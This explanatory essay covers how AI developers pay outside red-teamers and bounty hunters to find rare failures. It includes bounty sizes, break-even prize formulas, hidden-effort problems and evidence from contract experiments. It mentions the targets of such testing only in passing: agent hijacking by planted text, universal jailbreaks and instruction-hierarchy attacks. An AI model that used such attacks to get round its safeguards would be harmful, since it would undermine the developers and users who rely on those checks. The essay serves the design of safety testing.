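# How to pay outside testers who search for rare AI failures

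## How are outside testers of AI systems paid, and what makes a failure rare?

AI developers test their own systems, and they also pay outside people and firms to look for failures that their staff missed. Much of this work is called red-teaming, a term used in computer security for a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes a red team exercise as a structured search for flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by specialists who adopt an attacker's mindset. Developers also run bug bounties, in which they announce a payment for any reported flaw that they accept as real, new and within the programme's rules.

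OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the company's reasons. Outsiders notice risks that nobody had listed. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice. Outsiders also test safeguards that the builders already trust, and they bring knowledge of medicine, law or regional politics that an AI company may lack. They have fewer conflicts of interest than employees do, which makes their results easier to believe. This last advantage is fragile because the developer still pays the testers, and the payment terms determine what a tester gains by searching hard.

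### From software bounties to safety bounties

Bounties began in software, where companies and the independent researchers who probed their products had often treated each other as enemies. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) describe how bounties settled this conflict. The company pays the researcher for a discovery and gets time to repair the flaw before the public hears of it. Without a bounty, a researcher who finds a flaw can publish it or sell it to someone else.

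The rewards are very uneven. According to Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *AI Safety Bounties*, fewer than 1% of registered accounts on HackerOne, a large platform that runs bounties for other companies, have ever earned a cash prize, while the top 22 hackers have each earned more than $1 million. Many of those accounts presumably belong to people who never searched for anything, so real work goes unrewarded less often than the 1% figure suggests.

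Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI developers also offer bounties for bias and safety problems. They argued that people with no tie to a developer had little incentive to look for such problems and no formal channel for reporting them. They left several questions open, including how to set rates for flaws of different severity, how to judge submissions, and how to avoid rewarding the wrong work. They also warned that some properties are hard to discover even with a bounty, and that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give much assurance. Twitter ran an early trial in July 2021, offering bounties for biases in its image-cropping algorithm. OpenAI ran a feedback contest for ChatGPT in 2022.

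By 2023 Rethink Priorities could recommend three specific formats, with budgets:

| Format | Who may enter | Largest single prize | Expected prize money in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent body defines dangerous capabilities and pays whoever shows that a model has them | The public | $1 million | $500,000 |
| A developer's panel judges submissions against broad criteria | The public | $10,000 | $50,000 |
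| Vetted testers spend a week on a developer's private system | About 20 invited people | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The size of a prize depends on its rules. A payer who offers $1 million under vague criteria might owe it many times over, and strong testers avoid contests when they cannot tell in advance what will win. Precise and very demanding criteria allow a huge prize, and Rethink Priorities expected nobody to collect the largest ones. It also expected safety bounties to do less well than software bounties, because a company can often patch a software bug quickly, but a flaw in a model's behaviour is much harder to remove.

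### Four ways to pay a tester

Fixed pay is a fee per hour or per project that does not depend on what the tester finds. OpenAI (2023) promised to pay experts in its Red Teaming Network for the time they spent on projects. They would work under non-disclosure agreements and could commit as little as five hours a year. A recent listing, Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer*, offers $70 to $84 an hour for remote contract work.

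OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers several kinds of abuse and safety risk, including cases where an attacker's text hijacks an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a user's behalf). The programme excludes jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden), but OpenAI handles some of those in private campaigns.

One of these campaigns is now a standing, invitation-only bounty on biological risk, a subject that gives the company an obvious reason to choose who takes part. OpenAI (2026) selects applicants, requires secrecy and offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a protected model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. OpenAI may also reward partial successes at its discretion.

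In a contest, sponsors set aside the prize money beforehand and entrants compete for it. The security company Gray Swan opened one in October 2026 with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Sponsors know the total cost in advance, unlike those who fund an open bounty. Entrants face an extra uncertainty, because a good result may earn little if others do better.

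Many programmes combine these forms of payment. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI gave 127 remote workers base pay to try to make its models break higher-priority instructions. It also offered a bounty for each pairing of a model with a type of task. The pot was $30 multiplied by the number of workers assigned to the pairing, and those who succeeded shared it. Most pairings had 17 workers, so the usual pot was $510. Under this rule, each winner earns more on a hard task because fewer people share the money, and nobody gains by passing a working method to a colleague. Some outside testers get no money. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes experts rewarded with free use of a company's models, a chance of a job, or bragging rights.

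### Three meanings of "rare"

When Gray Swan opened its first public arena in September 2024, clever testers could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Developers have since made their models much harder to break. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that attacks now require more technical expertise, and that fewer people are both able and willing to attempt them. Testers are therefore more often looking for rare failures, meaning ones that an hour of competent testing is unlikely to reveal and that may not exist at all. Failures can be hard to find for different reasons, and the reason matters to whoever pays for the search.

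**Some failures are rare because they appear in few runs of the same input.** Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same input can produce a harmless answer in one run and a harmful one in another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures this with an "elicitation probability", the share of repeated runs in which a given input produces the unwanted behaviour, and reports many inputs for which the share is above zero but below 1%. For example, an agent that sorts email might forward a private file in one out of 200 runs on a particular message. A tester who tries the message once will almost certainly miss the failure, while about 600 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Most of the search is repetition, which a script can do. The tester can then prove the failure with a count, such as three leaks in 600 runs, and the logs.

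Such a finding fits badly with how bounties usually verify claims. OpenAI's public programme requires that planted text hijack an agent at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum essay from 2026, objects that some failures can do great damage even if they happen only once. It also quotes programme terms that leave some room for unreliable but high-impact exploits if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. Payers do need some protection against flukes, but a 50% threshold is a poor fit for a product with millions of users. If customers send the agent a million messages like the one above, it leaks the file about 5,000 times.

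**A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, even if those inputs always do.** A bookkeeping assistant might swap debits and credits whenever an invoice is dated 29 February and uses an unusual currency. If only one invoice in a million fits that description, repeating an ordinary invoice will never expose the error, and testing 10,000 random invoices has about a 1% chance of exposing it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies a simplified version of this problem, in which the model always returns its most likely next word, so only the choice of input is random. If the true probability of failure is far below one in *n*, then *n* random samples will nearly always contain no failures, and testers can't tell from that result whether the probability is one in ten billion or ten billion times smaller.

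A good guess about where the developer's own tests were thin helps a tester find a rare failure, and making that guess takes skilled attention. Proving the failure is easy, because the tester can hand over the invoice that triggers it and the payer can run it. The payer still does not know how often customers will meet the problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is a different task from estimating its probability, and a bounty for the example does not pay for the estimate.

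**There may be no failure to find.** Suppose forty testers spend a month looking for a universal jailbreak against a new safeguard, and none of them succeeds. There may be no such jailbreak, or all forty may have missed it. One success would prove that it exists, but without one the payer can judge only by which approaches the testers tried, how competently, and for how long. The search therefore has to be broad, and someone has to record the failed attempts. A pure bounty pays nothing for that record, even though it may be the most useful result of the month's work.

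These difficulties can combine. A trigger that appears in one input in a million may also cause a failure in only one run out of 200, and a tester searching for it cannot know beforehand that it exists.

### What the payer cannot see and what the tester can expect

Two testers each bill forty hours and report no failures. One spent the time trying carefully considered ideas, while the other ran an old script and read the news. The payer wanted skilled time and attention but often can't tell which tester provided it. Economists call this problem moral hazard, though "hidden effort" is a plainer name. Counting visible activity, such as completed tasks, does not solve it. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a paper from Anthropic's early red-teaming work, found that some crowdworkers filled in one template over and over because finishing more tasks in the same time earned them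 more.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give a worked example of how a developer might argue that its safeguards hold. They note that red-teamers may grow bored, or may own shares in the developer and prefer not to delay a release. To counter this, their hypothetical developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for results, pays bounty hunters only for success, and drops contractors who do much worse than their peers. Dropping the weakest contractors makes sense when failures are common enough to distinguish good testers from idle ones, but when nearly everyone finds nothing, diligent and idle testers get the same score.

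How often honest work finds nothing depends on the find rate, the chance that one hour of real search reveals a failure, given that the failure exists. *IH-Challenge* reports a related measure, success per attempt, which fell from 1.5% against an ordinary model to 0.4% against one that OpenAI had trained to resist, and to 0.2% once a monitor checked the answers. Workers made more attempts per task against the hardened versions, which the paper interprets as greater effort. But some of the increase may be because workers who succeed early can stop early.

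When the find rate is low, a tester's expected payment is well below the posted prize, because it equals the prize multiplied by the chance that it is paid. OpenAI's bounty for ordinary software flaws now advertises up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), but a tester cannot budget around the maximum. In OpenAI's 2022 feedback contest, 1,500 entries competed for 20 prizes of $500 in credits, so the average award per entry was less than $7. In *IH-Challenge*, the $510 pot was worth at most $30 to the average worker.

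Suppose a tester thinks there is a one in five chance that a universal jailbreak exists, and that they would find it at a rate of 1% an hour if it did. Forty hours of search would then succeed with a probability of about 6.6%. With a posted prize of $50,000, the expected payment is roughly $3,300, or $83 an hour, ignoring the chance that the report is rejected or a rival reports the jailbreak first. Mercor offers hourly wages in the same range. But a contractor earns that wage whether or not they really search, while a bounty hunter who searches honestly for all forty hours has a more than 90% chance of earning nothing.

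## How large must a bounty be when success is unlikely?

If the chance of finding an existing universal jailbreak drops from 1% to 0.1% an hour, a $50,000 prize falls far short of covering the cost of the search. Suppose an hour of the tester's time costs $60, including the paid work they give up, and they still think there is a 20% chance that such a jailbreak exists. Their chance of success in the next hour is then 0.2 × 0.001, or one in 5,000, so a $50,000 prize earns them $10 an hour on average. The prize must be $300,000 to raise that average to $60.

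The calculation assumes a risk-neutral tester, someone who cares about the average payment and is indifferent to how widely payments vary around it. For such a person:

*break-even prize = hourly cost ÷ (chance that the failure exists × find rate)*

The formula divides by two small numbers, so a modest disagreement about either one changes the required prize a lot. A tester who thinks there is a 40% chance that the jailbreak exists will search for $150,000, while one who thinks the chance is 5% will want $1.2 million. The required prize depends on the tester's own estimates, whatever the developer may know, so a developer that persuades everyone its safeguard is excellent makes outside search more expensive. An open bounty also tends to recruit people who are optimistic about finding a flaw, whether or not their optimism is justified.

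Zou (2026), in *Brave New Data*, obtains the same relation for a buyer who can't see how hard an expert searches and pays only for evidence the buyer can verify. In a simple version of the model, the buyer knows the probability μ that the fact in question is true. The expert chooses an effort q between 0 and 1, at a cost of kq²/2, and finds proof with probability μq. To get the expert to choose q, the buyer must offer a bonus of kq/μ, which doubles when μ halves. But the buyer pays the bonus with probability μq, so the expected payment is kq² whatever μ is.

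That is twice the cost of the effort, because each extra bit of effort costs more than the one before, and a bonus large enough to pay for the last bit overpays for the others. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), which models software bounties with competing researchers, also finds a reward of exactly twice the cost of searching. The $60 tester is not overpaid in this way because every hour costs them the same.

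### Each fruitless hour raises the price of the next

Each hour of searching that finds nothing is slight evidence that there is nothing to find. If a tester faces 1,000 safeguards that look alike, and each has a 20% chance of having a universal jailbreak, then 200 have one. After 1,000 hours of searching each safeguard, the tester has found about 126 of the 200 jailbreaks. Of the 874 safeguards with no find, 74 still have a jailbreak, so the chance that any one of them has a jailbreak is now about 8.4%. At that probability, the break-even prize is about $712,000.

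The general rule follows from the same count. Let *b* be the starting belief, *f* the find rate and *t* the hours searched so far. A failure that exists stays hidden through one hour with probability 1 − *f*, and through *t* hours with a probability very close to e^(−*ft*). Bayes' rule then gives:

*belief after t hours = b·e^(−ft) ÷ (b·e^(−ft) + 1 − b)*

Putting this belief into the break-even formula, with *c* for the hourly cost, gives:

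*break-even prize after t hours = (c ÷ f) × (1 + ((1 − b) ÷ b) × e^(ft))*

With the example's numbers, the prize is $60,000 × (1 + 4e^(*t*/1,000)). The tester would need $60,000 even if they knew that the jailbreak existed. The rest compensates them for doubt about whether it exists, and this part grows exponentially with *t*.

| Fruitless hours so far | Belief that the failure exists | Break-even prize | Expected payment for the next hour |
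|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $300,000 | $60 |
| 500 | 13.2% | $456,000 | $60 |
| 1,000 | 8.4% | $712,000 | $60 |
| 2,000 | 3.3% | $1.8 million | $60 |
| 3,000 | 1.2% | $4.9 million | $60 |
| 5,000 | 0.17% | $35.7 million | $60 |

The posted prize rises without limit, in inverse proportion to the chance of winning it, so the expected payment per hour stays constant. A developer that raised the prize this way for 1,000 hours would expect to pay about $55,600 in total, slightly less than the $60,000 for 1,000 hours at $60, because the tester stops on success. The developer would have an 87% chance of paying nothing and a 13% chance of paying between $300,000 and $712,000.

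Real programmes usually offer a fixed prize. At $300,000, this tester has no reason to continue after the first hour, because the break-even prize has already risen by about $240. A fixed prize of $500,000 supports about 600 hours of work, and $1 million, the largest prize in Rethink Priorities' recommendations, supports about 1,365. To keep the tester working through the thousandth hour, the developer has to offer $712,000 from the start. Its expected bill is then about $90,000, compared with $55,600 for a rising prize, because it overpays for the early hours. A rising prize is cheaper only if the tester actually works those hours. A tester who idled through the first 1,000 would be offered the $712,000 prize with their belief still at 20%, and could then expect to earn $142 an hour.

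*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies long-term contracts where the worker's ability, effort and beliefs are all private. It points out that a lack of success makes an able worker more pessimistic than a weak one. A better tester can therefore need a smaller prize to start but a larger one to continue. A tester with double the find rate, 0.002, will start for $150,000, half of what the slower tester needs. After 1,000 hours without a find, the faster tester's belief has fallen to 3.3%, and they need about $917,000 to continue, compared with $712,000 for the slower tester.

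A developer can end the search instead of continuing to raise the prize. In the slides *Contracts for Experimentation*, Halac and colleagues give the efficient stopping rule, which is to continue as long as the product of the belief, the success rate and the value of a success is at least the cost of working. If learning of the jailbreak is worth $2 million to the developer, the search in the example should end when belief falls to 3%, after about 2,090 hours.

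When effort is hidden, the buyer has reason to pay for less of it than is efficient. In Zou's model, with the buyer still knowing μ, the best bonus for proof of a very unlikely fact is half the loss that a wrong decision would cause. The bonus stays at half as the fact becomes less likely, and the buyer accepts less effort. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) similarly finds that funding for a research project of uncertain promise stops earlier than is efficient, whether or not the investor can observe how the entrepreneur uses the money. So a developer that pays sensibly for a rare failure will still tend to stop paying while some worthwhile search remains.

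### Why real testers need more than the break-even prize

In the example, a tester who works 100 hours gives up $6,000 and has about a 98% chance of earning nothing. A prize of roughly $315,000 makes up for this on average. Few people could rely on that average as the formula requires, since most will never run enough searches for their earnings to approach it.

Economists often model risk aversion by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. Under that assumption, the prize needed to justify the 100-hour gamble depends heavily on the tester's savings. Someone with $1 million would accept about $370,000, someone with $200,000 would want about $767,000, and someone with $50,000 would want $36 million. The last figure is absurd as a budget, but it follows from the assumption. Losing $6,000 is a serious setback for someone with $50,000, and a prize with a 2%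 chance of arriving must be enormous to make up for it when each extra million matters less than the one before. Actual people differ in their attitudes to risk, and some enjoy long odds.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) compares bug hunting to the St. Petersburg lottery, a coin-tossing game in which the pot doubles with every head and the player collects it at the first tail. The average winnings are infinite, yet hardly anyone will pay much to play. Bounty hunters have a worse deal than the gambler in one respect, because every step of the search takes effort. In records from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, Maillart and colleagues found that the chance of a further discovery fell faster than the reward for it rose, and that researchers moved on to newly launched programmes. The programmes studied contained many bugs, so at least part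 of the fall presumably came from people finding the easy ones first. A tester looking for a single jailbreak that may not exist has the same reason to leave, and would leave sooner if a newer programme offered better odds.

At forty hours a week, a 1,000-hour search takes about six months. The tester gives up $60,000 in income and ends with nothing 87% of the time. A larger bounty doesn't help with rent during the search, and a bank is unlikely to lend against a 13% chance of winning one. This restricts serious search to people with savings, people with another job, and firms. A firm can spread the risk, but it would need 37 unrelated searches of 100 hours each, at a total cost of $222,000, to have an even chance of at least one success. The developer is usually richer than any of these parties and better able to carry the risk, which is the main argument for paying testers by the hour.

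For a tester whose time is worth $60 an hour, OpenAI's $50,000 bounty on biological risk is worth pursuing only while each hour has at least a 0.12% chance of success. The tester who expected a 1% chance per hour of finding a jailbreak, if one exists, starts with an overall chance of 0.2% per hour and falls below the threshold after about 61 unsuccessful hours. If the find rate is one in 1,000 instead, the same tester never starts. A capped bounty can therefore stay open for a year without any search by people who do this calculation, and its sponsor may mistake the lack of reports for evidence that the model is safe.

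If the tester thinks a valid report has only a 50% chance of earning the prize, the break-even prize doubles from $300,000 to $600,000. Testers may doubt they will be paid because the rules are vague or a rival may report first. Raising the prize can increase this doubt, since a company has more reason to contest a claim for $700,000 than one for $7,000. The company can lower the break-even prize without offering more money by setting precise criteria for success and depositing the prize with a third party. Maillart and colleagues recommend smoother and more certain transactions because uncertainty about payment gives researchers a motive to sell on the black market.

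### Paying for correct work

All these problems come from paying only for finds. Paying for correct work instead creates a different difficulty when failures are rare, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described in 2025 as the human-AI contracting paradox. They studied people who check an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication, they show that the pay needed for consistent checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. A firm may then rationally delay the better system, give up on human checks, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff attentive.

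Suppose a firm pays a reviewer a fixed sum for each AI-drafted invoice that turns out to be correct. A proper check costs the reviewer $2 in time and catches any error. If the AI gets one invoice in 100 wrong, checking raises the chance of payment from 99% to 100%. For that one percentage point to be worth $2, the firm must pay $200 per correct invoice. If a better AI gets only one in 1,000 wrong, the firm must pay $2,000. It owes this sum for almost every invoice, even to a reviewer who approves them all without reading them.

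Workers can also free-ride on AI in investment work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds that better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay the worker more to prevent shirking. The worker's choice depends on how reliable they believe the AI is. In the model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), people who overrate an AI cut their own effort so much that a larger system can make the joint result worse.

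When every check costs the same, a reviewer has no reason to make only some of them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial figures in other AI systems' drafts. In almost every review, it looked up either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two close to the break-even point of the costs stated in the prompt. People may follow this pattern less closely.

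Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, turn the paradox into two theorems. In their model:

- The AI is wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer knows *p*.
- The reviewer chooses a level of effort that the payer cannot see. More effort catches a larger share *q* of the AI's errors, with diminishing returns, and costs more and more.
- Pay can depend on which final outputs are correct and on chance, but on nothing else. This covers payment per correct item, random spot checks and bonuses for overall accuracy.
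- Pay can never be negative, so the payer cannot fine anyone.

If pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and reviewers are risk-neutral, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort is at least *C/p*, where *p* is the error rate and *C* depends on the effort wanted. Under any other rule where more correct answers never reduce pay, the minimum for a risk-neutral reviewer is *C* log(1/*p*), and risk aversion raises it. When the error rate falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the first bound becomes 100 times larger, while the second only doubles. Both grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

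The proof starts from the accuracy of the final output, 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), because effort affects expected pay only through this number. Catching a slightly larger share of errors improves accuracy by just *p* times the increase in *q*, so the pay schedule needs a slope proportional to 1/*p* to make a noticeable difference to the reviewer's pay. Linear pay has the same slope everywhere and can't go below zero, so it must reach about *C/p* near perfect accuracy. A curved schedule can save money by being steep only near perfect accuracy. But the share of wrong outputs is also proportional to *p*, so the slope at any accuracy *x* must be at least some constant divided by 1 − *x*. Adding up those slopes as *x* approaches 1 gives the logarithm.

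This second argument requires one pay rule to keep the reviewer working at every possible error rate, and a firm that knows the current rate can do better. Suppose the AI gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong and the firm pays a lump sum only if a whole batch of 1,000 is flawless. A reviewer who checks nothing has a 37% chance of collecting, so about $3,200 is enough to make checking the whole batch worthwhile, or $3.20 per invoice instead of $2,000. If the AI improves to one error in 100,000, a reviewer who checks nothing collects 99% of the time, and the lump sum must rise to about $200,000. The firm could use larger batches, but it would still have to know whether every invoice in the batch is correct, and then it would have little need for a reviewer.

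A payment for each verified find avoids this growth. Suppose the firm pays $2,000 whenever the reviewer catches a real error, and the AI is wrong once in 1,000 invoices. Checking an invoice earns $2 on average, which covers its cost, and approving it unread earns nothing. If errors become ten times rarer, the reward must be ten times larger, but the firm pays it a tenth as often, so checking an invoice still earns $2 on average. In the notation of Yin and colleagues, the reward contains 1/*p* and the chance of paying it contains *p*, so the two cancel, as they do in the break-even formula for testers. Under pay for accuracy, the reward also contains 1/*p*, but the firm pays it nearly every time, so the expected payment grows as errors become rarer.

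The theorems don't cover this arrangement because they exclude contracts that depend on whether the reviewer corrected a wrong draft. Fines would also work. A $2,000 penalty for each missed error gives the same incentive and is rarely charged, but a payer who can't collect fines has to add $2,000 to every payment and withhold it when the reviewer misses an error. Yin and colleagues keep payments positive and propose planting errors so that the reward for effort doesn't depend on how often the AI fails on its own.

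An invoice reviewer can accept being paid for each error found. If they check 1,000 invoices a week and one in 1,000 has an error, they catch about one error a week, and the bonuses even out over a year. A tester looking for a universal jailbreak can't live on their expected pay, even though it is just as steady, because they may never be paid and the jailbreak may not exist.

A developer could try to spare testers this risk by paying for a correct verdict instead of a find. It would promise a testing firm a fixed sum if the firm's report, "jailbreak" or "no jailbreak", proves right. The sum that keeps the firm searching through the thousandth hour in the running example is again about $712,000, because one more hour improves the verdict only if it finds the jailbreak. The developer would have a 13% chance of paying a bounty of that size, for an expected cost of about $90,000. It would pay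 for a correct verdict 93% of the time, for an expected cost of about $660,000. A firm that did no work and reported "no jailbreak" would be right 80% of the time and could expect $570,000.

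## Does a fixed, fair wage buy real search?

Paying by the hour is the simplest way to spare testers the risk of earning nothing. In the running example, a developer could hire the tester at $60 an hour for up to 1,000 hours and end the contract when the tester finds a universal jailbreak. The developer would expect to pay about $55,600, compared with $90,000 for a fixed prize that would motivate the same search.

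Fixed pay also attracts people who cannot afford an uncertain income, such as a virologist with a mortgage who would be the right person to test a biology safeguard. And it lets the developer decide where testers look. Testers paid by bounty search only where they think they are most likely to find a failure per hour of work, while those on a fixed fee lose no income by spending a week on an unpromising part of the system, such as requests in a language that few testers speak.

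Another argument for a fixed wage is that the work can harm testers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) gathers accounts of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers who spend their days playing malicious users. Many of these testers are not full-time employees and may have no health benefits. The strain comes from the hours they spend testing, whether or not they find a failure, so testers paid only for finds will often endure it unpaid.

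### The same report from honest and idle testers

In the example, a tester who searches honestly for 1,000 hours reports "nothing found" 87% of the time, while an idle tester always reports it. If the developer starts out thinking a tester is equally likely to be honest or idle, that report raises the chance of idleness only from 50% to 53%. A longer record helps little. An honest tester who searched ten unrelated safeguards for 1,000 hours each, which would take about five years, would still have a 26% chance of finding nothing in any of them.

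Under fixed pay, the developer also pays for idle hours. If more than about 38% of the billed hours are idle, each hour of real search costs the developer more than it would with the $712,000 prize.

The false confidence may do more harm than the wasted fees. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the evidence in a clean result by comparing how often the same test would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. An idle tester would succeed against neither kind, so their clean result doesn't change the odds. In the running example, the developer would think that 1,000 hours of fruitless searching had cut the chance of a jailbreak from 20% to 8.4%, but if the testers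 had been idle, the chance would still be 20%.

### Do people repay a generous wage with effort?

Perhaps testers who feel well treated will search hard even when nobody can enforce it. *Fairness and Contract Design* (Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, 2007) tested this idea on students in Munich. Half played employers and half played workers. Each worker met a different, anonymous employer in each of ten rounds, so nobody could build a reputation. The worker chose an effort level from 1 to 10. The employer earned 10 tokens (€1) per level, while the worker's cost rose from nothing at level 1 to 20 tokens at level 10.

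Employers could offer up to three kinds of contract:

- **Trust contract:** the employer pays a fixed wage and asks for a certain effort.
- **Incentive contract:** the employer also spends 10 tokens on a check that works one time in three, and fines a worker up to 13 tokens if the check catches them falling short.
- **Bonus contract:** the employer pays a wage and promises a bonus for good effort, but is free to break the promise.

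A worker who cares only about money should choose level 1 under the trust and bonus contracts. Under the incentive contract, the expected fine is about 4.3 tokens, just enough to enforce level 4, which costs the worker 4 tokens.

Fehr and colleagues ran some sessions in which employers could offer only trust and incentive contracts. Workers gave the minimum effort in 37 of the 58 trust contracts they accepted. Higher wages had some effect. No worker on a wage below 10 tokens exceeded the minimum, while 17 of the 30 on wages above 20 did. But 10 extra tokens of wage raised effort by only 0.4 of a level, worth 4 tokens to the employer, and employers lost an average of 2.4 tokens per trust contract. They earned 8.6 tokens on incentive contracts that demanded no more effort than the fine could enforce, and lost 7.6 on those that demanded more. By the last three rounds, over 80% of offers were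 incentive contracts.

Once employers could promise a bonus, none offered a trust contract, and they chose the bonus contract in 202 of 230 cases. Effort under the bonus contract averaged about 5.2, versus 2 to 3 under most incentive contracts, and employers made an average profit of 27 tokens. When workers gave more than the minimum effort, 21% of employers paid none of the promised bonus. But on average, each extra level of effort earned the worker another 2.86 tokens. Up to level 7, that was more than the extra effort cost them.

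Fehr and colleagues explain these results with a model in which 40% of people dislike unequal outcomes enough to share a gain equally, and the other 60% care only about their own money. Under a trust contract, only the fair-minded workers repay a high wage with effort, so the employer recovers at most 0.7 tokens of each extra token. Under a bonus contract, selfish workers also have a reason to work, because there is a 40% chance that their employer is fair-minded and will reward them. Fair-minded workers hold back because they hate being cheated. The model predicts an average effort of 5, close to what the students did. In the model, it is also better for the worker to trust the employer than the reverse, because the worker risks only the cost of the effort, while an employer who pays up front risks the whole wage.

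Employers in this experiment saw each worker's effort before deciding on the bonus. A developer that reads "nothing found" hasn't seen how hard the tester searched, so it can't reward that effort. It could promise a discretionary bonus for finds, but that would be a bounty with a weaker guarantee of payment. The trust contract is therefore the closest match to hourly testing, and most workers under it made only the minimum effort, even though their employers would find out.

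Other experiments have found more support for generous wages. Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl found in 1993 that employers recovered the cost of high wages, but under their rules a high wage cost the employer little if the worker then shirked. A developer owes an idle tester the full fee, so the Munich rules are a better guide to paying testers, at least for one-off contracts between strangers.

### Who takes a fixed wage?

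People on fixed wages may produce less because the wage weakens their incentive, or because less productive people are keener to take it. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2025) describes a field experiment that separates these explanations. Herbst hired 3,030 people on Prolific, an online platform for short tasks, to type out handwritten sentences for five minutes. They did not know until afterwards that they were in an experiment. Everyone could earn 3 cents per correct sentence, and all but a control group could instead take a fixed wage, set at random between $1.20 and $21 an hour. After people had chosen, Herbst raised some of the lower wages to $21 without warning.

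The average worker produced $7.91 worth of sentences an hour at the piece rate. Taking a fixed wage reduced this by about $0.51, or 6.4%. Raising the wage offer by 10% drew in a worker whose output was 1.6% higher relative to the average. People who accepted $3 an hour or less and then had a surprise raise to $21 produced $5.65 an hour, while those who accepted at least $10.80 and ended up on the same $21 produced $7.47. The pattern remained after adjusting for experience, employment and demographics, so a client could not have removed it by reading applications more carefully.

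Paying typists more than they expected had no detectable effect on their output, although a higher wage announced in advance did attract better typists.

Herbst also estimates that 61% of the workers would give up some expected earnings for a fixed wage. This supports the insurance argument, even though the job took only five minutes and the piece rate was fairly predictable. People should value a fixed wage much more when the alternative is a six-month search that will probably earn nothing.

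Because of selection, a developer who pays a low hourly fee will tend to attract weak testers and leave the strong ones to the bounty programmes. The 6.4% loss of output is probably a poor guide to how much testers would shirk. Herbst could count sentences, and clients on Prolific can reject bad work, which damages a worker's rating, so even people on fixed wages had to meet a minimum standard. A tester who reports no failures faces no such standard unless the developer creates one.

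### What made auditors in Gujarat more honest?

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year, and the factories normally choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the results of these audits were largely fictional. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of readings exceeded the legal limit, while independent engineers found that 59% did. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the measurements cost, so some auditors presumably never took them.

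The researchers placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. The rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

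False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories responded by polluting less.

The improvement can't be credited entirely to the fair flat fee, because the other changes were introduced at the same time. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. But several audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so differences in the firms' quality or wealth can't explain the improvement.

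The fee increase also looks too small to have worked on its own. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per factory, but taking the measurements cost them about 26,000 more than inventing them. An auditor who cared only about money and expected no checks would have taken the larger fee and kept inventing measurements.

The evidence for accuracy pay and checking is more direct, though neither comparison was randomised. When accuracy pay began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, after allowing for trends. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old rules after engineers unexpectedly checked one of their clients in that group. Most likely, the flat fee made honest work affordable and stopped rewarding lenient reports, random assignment prevented factories from choosing a lenient auditor, and checks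 gave auditors a reason to do the work.

A good wage can make checks more effective because it gives the worker something to lose. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. The same applies to testers. Suppose a developer examines a random 20% of a tester's weeks closely enough to detect idleness. If it finds an idle week, it withholds that week's fee and ends the contract. At $60 an hour, an idle tester saves $2,400 worth of time a week and has a 20% chance of losing the $2,400 fee, an expected loss of $480. Losing the contract adds nothing to this loss, because the tester could earn $60 an hour elsewhere.

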